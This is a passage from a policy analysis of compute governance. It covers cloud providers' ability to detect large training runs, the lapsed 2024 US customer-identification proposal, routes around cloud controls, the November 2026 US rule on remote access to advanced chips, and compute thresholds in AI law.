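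These results are good, but they come from small or artificial settings. Kimpson tested a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The check also fails if the operator corrupts the recording of declared work, and it can fail without raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar cycle also triggered their detector.

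In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found that the one method that often escaped their meter needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training. A developer using this method has to rent roughly two to four times as much compute, and the extra chips or hours appear in the billing records.

False alarms are a problem here too. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day, so an inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time.

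Checking how much compute each customer rents before running a classifier helps even more. Suppose 10,000 customers rent AI chips and 20 of them rent enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of customers would produce about 300 false alerts if the provider screened everyone, but probably none or one if it screened only those 20. Billing records therefore contain most of the useful information for a rule about large training runs, and the provider needs the classifier only for the few customers above the threshold.

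Ansari points out that the boundary between training and inference is also weakening, because developers can increasingly improve a model's performance by using more compute while it answers or by adapting a finished model. A provider could then classify every job correctly and still miss some of the work a regulator cares about.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of sensitive commercial information among the risks of governing compute. The second risk is awkward for cloud companies that compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic and develops rival models. A duty to examine customers' work closely would give Google a legal reason to study a competitor's training runs.

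The usual reply is that many rules need only coarse data. To enforce a ban on dealing with listed organisations, a provider needs to know who the customer is and who owns it. To enforce a reporting threshold, it needs to know the number of chips, the hours and perhaps the type of work. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their readings contain no training data, code or model. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, so the rules would not cover nearly all individuals and most companies.

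This reply is convincing for thresholds but does not settle the matter. The type and timing of a company's work can be a trade secret even when the contents remain private. Physical measurements can also reveal the contents, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people recovered a model's design, and even users' text, from similar signals. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so an inspector could probably work with much coarser recordings and keep less of what a spy would want. Nobody seems to have shown how coarse a recording must be to be safe.

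Coarse data also cannot support a rule that depends on the purpose of the work, unless the customer's identity reveals it.

### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

The United States came close to giving cloud companies some of these duties. According to the National Law Review, President Trump issued an executive order in January 2021 on foreign misuse of US cloud services in cyberattacks, and President Biden's October 2023 order, which set the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, added AI. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement both orders.

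The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing on which customers run their own software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), a law firm's summary, US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services to train large AI models. The Commerce Secretary could exempt some providers and restrict or forbid service to customers from certain places.

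For the identity checks, a provider would have had to collect at least the customer's name, address, email, telephone number, and means and source of payment, according to the consultancy Ankura. It would also have had to identify any foreign owner with a stake of at least 25% in the customer or substantial control over it, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Providers would have had a year to comply once the rule became final, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

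The department took comments until 29 April 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use but objected to much of the method. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* makes four main criticisms:

1. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking Americans for proof of their status as well.
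2. Providers would have to keep records for long periods, including the address and time of every login. This goes against the principle of collecting as little data as possible, and might conflict with European privacy law.
3. When a provider learned that a customer might be training a powerful model, it would have to send the government details that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy statute, forbids it to disclose without a subpoena or similar process.
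4. The description of the AI models covered was vague enough to include many harmless ones.

The third criticism is the hardest to answer by adjusting the rule's details, because an agency rule cannot override a statute. CDT suggested dropping the disclosure duty, limiting it to companies the statute doesn't cover, or explaining how it could be compatible with the statute.

The reporting duty also depended on what the provider knew, so it might have encouraged providers to know less, as the Prodigy ruling threatened to do for online services. Tying the duty to the number of chips rented would remove that incentive, because a provider always knows how many chips it rents out.

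The proposal, the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), seems to have lapsed. The revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order behind the identity checks survived, and a March 2026 Federal Register notice still listed it among the measures under a continuing national emergency. But an online tracker showed no final rule matching the proposal in February 2026, which is weaker evidence of a lapse than an official withdrawal would be.

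Narrower customer checks have since returned. The export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have ties to China or other arms-embargoed countries (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

### Routes around a cloud control

A customer whom a cloud company refuses, or who would rather not answer its questions, has four main alternatives.

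Switching to another provider under the same law is the customer's least promising way to avoid oversight, because it helps only if that provider is careless or if the customer divides its work so that no single provider sees a reportable amount. Criminals use the same trick on banks when they split up payments. Heim and colleagues propose a common reporting format so that a regulator can add up one customer's use across providers. Rahman and Tajdari note that this works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

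A provider in another country may have no such duties. The best-known example is Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which US export rules did not clearly restrict until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Customers could still have avoided the 2024 proposal by using a non-American cloud, since it would have bound only US providers and their resellers.

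Resellers hide a customer's identity better than they hide how much compute it uses. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips and passes them all to one developer, the company that runs the data centre still sees 10,000 chips working together but doesn't know who is using them. The 2024 proposal tried to close this gap by making resellers check their own customers.

The last alternative is to buy the chips. The Super Micro allegations imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so 6,500 would cost roughly $115 million, not counting the building and power supply. That is beyond most criminals but not beyond a state or a large company. A barred buyer may also have to evade export controls. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought smuggled chips were probably going into private clusters rather than public clouds, because a cloud company that openly used them would risk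 its business with Nvidia. If so, cloud controls would miss much of the compute that gets past chip controls.

### How the size of the job changes the answer

A customer that needs one server can move to far more places than a customer that needs a hundred thousand connected chips, but Premise 5 treats every customer as equally able to move.

The cloud census that Lehdonvirta and colleagues took in October 2023 shows this pattern, although its numbers are now out of date. It found 101 regions with AI-capable GPUs in 30 countries, but only 48 offered the A100, which was then three years old, and nine offered the new H100. Eight of those nine were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The experts added that some regions had so few GPUs that customers could train only models of limited size there in a reasonable time. The census left out smaller clouds and Google's own chips,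 so customers had somewhat more choice than these figures indicate.

If a law bound every owner named in Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, along with the Chinese companies counted there as a group, a barred customer would have to rely on the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by smaller firms and unknown owners. The table gives rough estimates of how much of that stock different jobs would need.

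| Job | H100-equivalents | Share of the remaining stock |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 0.0002% |
| Threshold in the November 2026 export rule | About 760 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at peak speed | 6,500 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at peak speed | 65,000 | 2% |
| All the compute one leading developer used in December 2025 | 620,000–1.74 million | 18–52% |

The second row converts the rule's limit of 12 million TPP. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), this limit applies to the combined TPP of linked data centres.

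Bypass is harder for large jobs than the table suggests, because the remaining chips belong to many owners in many places and most are presumably busy. A run that needs 65,000 well-connected chips cannot use 8,000 separate servers. Even so, a firm outside the hyperscalers could host a run as large as those in the table's middle rows, though not everything that a company like OpenAI does. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation, it found about 86,000 chips. If they were about as fast as H100s and could all work together, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week at peak speed.

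A control that is hard to avoid today may also become easy to avoid, even if the law and the customer stay the same. As the stock of compute grows, more hosts can run a job of fixed size. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that needs 2% of the remaining stock now would need only about 0.3% two years later.

These differences change the result of the earlier model, which assumed that 50% of prohibited use escapes a downstream control. Under that assumption, upstream placement in the example with H = 10B is better only when the prohibited share exceeds 6.5%. If only 20% escaped, as might be true of the largest jobs, the threshold would rise to 22%. If 90% escaped, which seems plausible for small jobs, it would fall to about 3%. So premise 5 describes small jobs reasonably well but the largest jobs poorly.

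This helps rules aimed at frontier training, but it helps less against harms that need little compute. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems can have impressive abilities in some fields with far less compute than frontier models use. Their proposal to exempt small-scale computing would leave such systems outside the rules, though cloud controls would probably do little about them anyway.

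### When the operator is also the developer

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in data centres they own, so the developer and the operator are the same company. In December 2025 their AI laboratories were using about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, just over half of the 6.1 million that Epoch AI estimated for the five leading developers. Even if they rented some of this capacity, a large part of frontier development had no outside cloud company watching it.

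Heim and colleagues anticipated this, and say that a technology company should not escape the rules by labelling its work "internal provision" or by failing to count itself as a customer. Extending the duty closes the legal gap, but the gatekeeper and the possible wrongdoer, in Kraakman's terms, would still be the same party. Google's cloud division would be keeping records on Google's own laboratory, and the same management would decide what to report. The company would be even less reliable as an enforcer than as a witness, since it would have to cut off its own project.

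Technical tests also depend on who controls the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only the software it runs, from a hardware operator, who controls the whole machine. A provider can rely on its own readings to check a tenant, but an operator could report false readings, so these are of little use unless the hardware protects them from tampering.

An outside probe or power meter avoids that problem because the inspector owns the instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that their probe would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would be less intrusive, but it detects only that someone is training a model. Regulators already know that Google and Meta train models, and would want to know how large a run is and whether the company took the required precautions.

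Kraakman required a gatekeeper to be willing as well as able to prevent misconduct. A cloud provider may be unwilling even when it is a separate company from its customer. Microsoft has had a close partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. A provider that depends on one customer for a large share of its income has a strong reason not to refuse or report it.

For developers that own their data centres, some of the best independent evidence comes from upstream suppliers. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips Meta has bought. For Google's own chips, the equivalent figure would have to come from Broadcom or the factories that make the chips. These figures can be used to estimate the most these companies could train, but not to tell what they are training.

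## Export control and the problem of rented compute

US export controls on AI chips aim to deny computing capacity to companies from named countries, above all China. To enforce the controls, officials need to know who owns a company and where the chips are, but very little about what the chips run. Controls on chip sales work well as long as companies use only chips they possess. But a company in Shenzhen can remotely train a model on chips in Malaysia that it has never bought or imported. In November 2026 the United States tried to close this gap with a rule that makes the supply of chips depend on who will use them.

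### Why the controls began with the chip

The October 2022 controls took little account of how Chinese buyers would use the chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI. If the military can draw on any leading Chinese company, sanctions on military bodies alone achieve little, so Washington restricted the whole country's access to high-end chips.

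A government that takes this view wants to prohibit nearly all of the target's advanced computing. In that case, as the earlier model showed, the fact that chip makers don't know how their chips are used (premise 3) is only a weak reason against imposing controls on them.

The first controls mostly depended on a chip's destination. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The 2023 rule did not expressly state whether "for an entity" included selling that entity computing time, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies took the omission to mean that such sales were allowed.

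### How Chinese companies came to rent

Chinese companies rented restricted chips early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek used cloud providers and other third parties to access Nvidia's A100. Renting later grew into an industry. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced US chips, far out of proportion to their economies, and new data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) finds that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

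Renting chips was attractive because it appeared to be lawful and required no building or power supply, whereas smuggled chips carry a mark-up and a legal risk. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

The best available estimate of how much compute China rents comes from the think tank IFP. In October 2026, it estimated that remote access would provide about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia, and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The share has to be estimated because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips. If IFP is right, and if smuggled chips still make up about a third of the compute inside China, as Epoch AI's figures implied for the end of 2025, smuggling and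 renting together supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Even if DePue is right, his claim does not show whether the companies rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones.

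### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau accepts comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" because an executive order requires the new term, which does not refer to a more powerful kind of system.

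The bureau announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Such disagreement matters because the bureau has to enforce the rule.

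The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The restricted companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A supplier of chips has to go through these steps:

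1. It finds out whether the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", or will do so. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved.
2. To do so, it obtains the data centre's own records of its customer checks. These must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries.
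3. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. If the supplier knows of such a use, it needs a licence. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.
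5. If the supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient that a later change to a prohibited use will need the bureau's authorisation.

Several details prevent simple evasion of the threshold. Separate sites count as one if they are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. The bureau added the ownership checks partly to deal with corporate restructurings and spin-offs. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, a customer from an unrestricted country falls within the rule if it trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training or provides models to a restricted company. The last category could include an ordinary AI developer with a Chinese business client, and it is unclear how much of that developer's compute would then count.

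It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. WilmerHale describes the bureau as counting the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests a single total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), however, advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 700 H100s from one operator, each would be under the limit, but together they would have about nine times the limit.

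A second test comes from the 2023 rule. The bureau now interprets "for an entity" as including cases where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The two tests catch different arrangements. If a data centre with 500 H100s rents 300 to a Chinese company, the customer gets only 4.7 million TPP but 60% of the site's compute, so the 2023 rule applies. If a site with 100,000 H100s rents 5,000 to the same company, the customer gets only 5% of the compute but 79 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies.

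### Recommender systems, the 90-day deadline and five countries

Section 744.24 does not apply to compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to the bureau. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. The exemption benefits online retailers and social media companies, and implies that the US government regards some Chinese computing as harmless.

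It is also the part of the rule that depends most on what the chips run. The supplier's report must list the customer, the amount of compute and the checks performed, but nobody in the chain can easily confirm whether a cluster is used "exclusively" for recommendations. The classifiers described earlier would be little help, because recommender systems need training too. Katten also sees a possible contradiction, since one passage in the preamble suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

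A data centre that already provided restricted companies with significant compute before the rule's publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open what happens to an operator that applies and receives no answer in time, and which factors the bureau will weigh in reviewing applications.

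The licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends only on location. Requirements of this kind now cover about 45 countries. For the five new ones, the bureau will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the quantity and the TPP. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so a US cloud company may import chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

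### What 12 million TPP can do

Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The National Law Review gives equivalents for newer hardware, such as 223 Nvidia B300 chips or four of Nvidia's largest racks. The 95 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling, whereas the bureau's May 2025 guidance had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

In the 16-bit format common in training, an H100 performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Assume that a real run achieves 40% of that:

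758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year

This is just under 10²⁵ FLOP a year. At that rate, a customer would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the 2023 executive order required a report. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s on the same assumptions, or 43 times the threshold. The limit is therefore strict for frontier training, and a restricted company would have to spread a run of that size over dozens of data centres that did not count as linked.

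The limit is much looser for running a finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A Chinese company could serve a modest number of users from a few hundred rented H100s without a licence.

The low threshold applies to the access that restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data centre, so Garcia Herrero overstates its reach in writing that it "covers almost any AI data center". A large European data centre with no such customers needs no licence under section 744.24, although its suppliers still need its records.

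### Control over operators through the supply of chips

The rule covers a downstream activity, renting out compute, but the government applies pressure through the chip. Applying the three earlier meanings of placement to each stage of a chip's life shows this most clearly.

| Stage | Who needs the licence | Who has the facts | What the government can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The supplier | The data centre, which passes its records to the supplier | The shipment |
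| Change of use after delivery | The owner, the operator or another party making the change | The data centre | Permission for the new use, and later shipments |
| Rental that began before the rule | The data centre | The data centre | Later shipments |

At the first stage, the arrangement avoids much of the supposed trade-off because the government gets facts about customers that the few chip suppliers would not otherwise have. The government does not have to license thousands of cloud companies around the world, because a company that wants Nvidia's chips has to satisfy Nvidia or whoever sells it the servers.

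The pressure to comply is weaker once the chips are installed. An operator that expects to buy more chips still has a strong reason to, because at the industry's recent growth rate, one year without new supply would leave it with about 40% of the capacity of a rival that kept pace. An operator that only wants to earn what it can from its existing chips would lose much less. The bureau also threatens to put foreign companies involved in evasion on its Entity List, and to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

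This also depends on how well the data centre checks its customers. The operator earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen, and the supplier earns money from the operator. Presuming knowledge deals with missing records, but it does less about records that are complete but false. Location checks such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would not help, because a chip in Johor rented to a Chinese company is still at the location listed in its export papers.

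The National Law Review notes that section 744.24 does not apply to chips in US data centres, because they have never been exported. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that analysts see this as a loophole, because Chinese companies can still lease capacity there. The omission is strange for a rule meant to stop remote access, though US authorities can investigate a domestic operator far more easily than a foreign one.

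### The dispute over legal authority

Federal officials held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bureau reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale describes the new rule as a significant exception to that position, and doubts that the bureau has statutory authority for all of it.

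The bureau replies that it still regulates goods. Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip, and the bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

This argument is much stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. Export licences have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods, so refusing to ship chips to a data centre because of its customers is fairly conventional. Requiring a licence from a Malaysian company that already owns its chips and signs a new tenant is a bigger step, because only the service crosses a border. The 90-day deadline has the weakest basis, because it applies to rentals that began before the rule existed and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition a licence would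 lift.

The bureau's most contentious claim is that the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a restricted company was the main remote user. It advises companies that broke the rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Operators had reason to think the rule did not cover these data centres, given the earlier advice and the bureau's 2025 statement that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited computing services to China. An operator that discloses now would be admitting to a violation it could plausibly deny, so the bureau may learn less than it hopes.

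Congress could settle most of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department express power to control remote access by foreign persons to items under its export rules. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden. In early December 2026 the Act was still one of several chip bills that some lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,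 2026) describes support in both parties for tighter chip controls.

WilmerHale points out that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. Defenders of the rule can reply that asking Congress to make a power explicit does not concede that the power is missing. That reply is reasonable for shipments, but less so for the parts of the rule that govern the service itself. A new statute would also allow controls on compute in the United States, which controls on chip exports cannot reach.

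### Comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinds the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had already abandoned in May 2025. The Diffusion Rule approached the same problem by limiting how much compute could accumulate in most of the world.

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers: the United States and 17 close partners in the first, China and the other arms-embargoed countries in the third, and every other country in the second. Each second-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota through an agreement with Washington, and orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer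 per year needed no licence.

The rule dealt with renting through certifications and caps. For certain purchases, first-tier buyers had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside the tier, which included renting out access, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Approved cloud companies from the first tier could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside it. That cap was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules.

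| | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where suppliers need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions | About 45 countries, plus any foreign data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP |
| Limits on other buyers | Country quotas; 26.9 million TPP a year per customer without a licence | None on quantity |
| Renting | Buyers' promises and caps on where cloud companies could build | Licence above the threshold |
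| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Main information needed | Destination and quantity | Who owns the data centre's customers |

For example, a Polish company ordering 2,000 H100s would have needed a licence or another exemption under the Diffusion Rule, because Poland was not in the first tier and the order comes to 31.7 million TPP. Under the new rule, the company can buy as many as it likes unless it sells a large amount of computing to restricted companies.

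In the earlier model's terms, the Diffusion Rule blocked more permitted use (r) so that less prohibited use would escape (e). A quota limits what can leak out of a country even if nobody knows who the customers are. The new rule blocks far less permitted use, but how much prohibited use escapes depends on how well operators identify their customers. Nobody can compare the results, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

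### Selling chips against renting them out

A government willing to allow a rival country some compute can let that country's companies buy chips or rent them. US policy in 2026 has allowed both in principle. In January, the US began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as the H200. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a cap on shipments to China at 50% of those to US customers and testing of the chips by a third-party laboratory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that applicants must list intended remote users in China, Cuba and several other countries. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

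The main argument for renting out chips instead of selling them is that the supplier can later cut off access. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 H100s that last five years, and the US government decides after one year that it should no longer have them. If the company bought the chips, it keeps four more years of computing, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit format at 40% of peak speed, whereas if it rented them, it gets nothing more once the operator closes the account. Barnett also argues that governments can track new chip production more easily than chips already sold, and that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

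Renting also creates the billing and usage records described earlier. A government gets almost no comparable information about chips in a private Chinese data centre, whatever the buyer promised in its licence application.

Both advantages have limits. Closing an account stops future work but does not undo what the customer has already computed. A company that finishes training a model in Malaysia can copy it home, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at only about one terabyte. Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips than Washington was willing to sell them. The operator must also be willing to act on a US request, which is likely for a US cloud company, less certain for an independent firm in Southeast Asia, and doubtful for a Chinese one. Alibaba Cloud alone has six data centres in Malaysia, according to UA.News.

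Critics argue that the new limits will push customers towards rival suppliers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has repeatedly said that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, and The Straits Times reports a fear that the world will split into separate US and Chinese technology systems. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restricting remote access would probably also slow AI development in the United States. The limits have also disrupted business in Southeast Asia. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle* reports that Nvidia's server partners halted deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, and that banks suspended a $500 million loan to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to supply TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

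The argument's strength depends on how quickly the rivals can deliver. If Chinese companies lost all the rented capacity in IFP's estimate, compute inside China would have to grow by about a third to replace it. That would take less than four months if it grew as fast as the world's has, but about a year if it grew by 30% annually. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, which suggests the slower end, and the replacement chips would be weaker. Chinese companies don't sound as if they have an easy substitute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China would have less advanced compute, and that the rule would probably affect training timelines for Tencent's next models.

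The critics' argument is stronger over the long term. A company that has lost rented capacity once will value a supplier that Washington cannot control, even if its chips are worse. Alibaba is already designing its own AI chips and plans large data-centre investments in China and abroad. But a ban on sales creates the same incentive, so the argument is a reason to loosen export controls in general, not to favour selling chips over renting them out.

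If Washington wants to allow China some access, renting chips looks better than selling them, provided the operator is under US or allied jurisdiction and the amount is well below what frontier training needs. The worst combination is to sell chips for use inside China while nobody checks who rents the same chips elsewhere, which was roughly the situation between January and November 2026.

### Which placement suits export control

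The case for an upstream duty in export control is clearer than the trade-off argument suggests. The government wants to block nearly everything the target does with advanced chips, so it loses little by placing the duty on suppliers who cannot see workloads. It still needs facts about ownership and location, which since 2022 have increasingly been available only in data centres. Section 744.24 sensibly keeps the duty on the few firms that supply chips and requires them to collect these facts from operators.

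A purely downstream control would be worse for this goal. It would have to bind cloud companies in dozens of countries whose governments have no dispute with China, and a customer refused by one company could go to another. But a purely upstream control would leave about a quarter of China's compute uncovered, if IFP is right.

The recommender exemption is the exception because it permits some Chinese computing depending on its use, so Washington has to rely on the customer and the operator to know what the chips are running. Each further exemption for harmless uses would make the control more dependent on the firms that are hardest to supervise.

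The combined approach works only while foreign operators need US-controlled chips. If a data centre in Johor could buy Chinese chips of similar quality, neither the sales licence nor the conditions on renting would have much effect. Loosening the rules might delay the switch to Chinese chips, but it would also make more compute available now. The conditions on renting are probably more useful in the next few years than later, because Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia. But the bureau has not yet shown that it can process the licences those conditions depend on.

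## Licensing and reporting of large training runs

Export control tries to deny one group of companies nearly all advanced compute. A government trying to oversee the training of powerful models wants most large uses of compute to go ahead, but it needs to know when a developer is planning or has started a particular run, who is responsible for it and how large it is.

A broad control is a poor way to regulate large training runs because most of the world's AI compute is not used to train frontier models. In the earlier model, an upstream control was worse than no control when the government wanted to prohibit only 1% of use. A rule for large training runs has to distinguish those runs from other uses of compute, which a chip maker cannot do.

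### Notification, reporting and licensing

A notification duty requires a developer to tell the government that it plans a large run or has begun one. A reporting duty requires the developer to provide information about the run or the finished model, such as the compute used, the safety tests or any serious incidents. A licensing duty forbids the developer to go ahead until the government agrees.

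Most reports on a training run can wait until it is over, when the developer knows how much compute it used. Notification and licensing come before the run, so they depend on a plan that the developer can change or understate. Licensing also requires someone who can stop an unlicensed run, which is why Heim and colleagues included enforcement among the four roles of compute providers.

Licensing also burdens developers more than notification and reporting, which block no permitted use and so require little beyond staff time. Even if the government refuses nobody, developers must wait for approval. If officials took 30 days to review a 90-day run, and the developer had already reserved its chips, those chips would sit idle or do less valuable work for those 30 days.

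### Compute thresholds in law

Most laws that target large training runs identify them by the number of FLOP used. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises three of these laws, including the 2023 executive order. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP, instead of the usual 10²⁶, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required developers to disclose how they managed risk and cybersecurity. It also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

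The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

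| Rule | Threshold | Who is bound | Can anyone else confirm the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Developers, and owners of very large clusters | Only partly, because a cluster report does not give the size of a run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of general-purpose models | No independent technical check, according to Ansari |
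| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers | No outside check among the duties Rahman lists |

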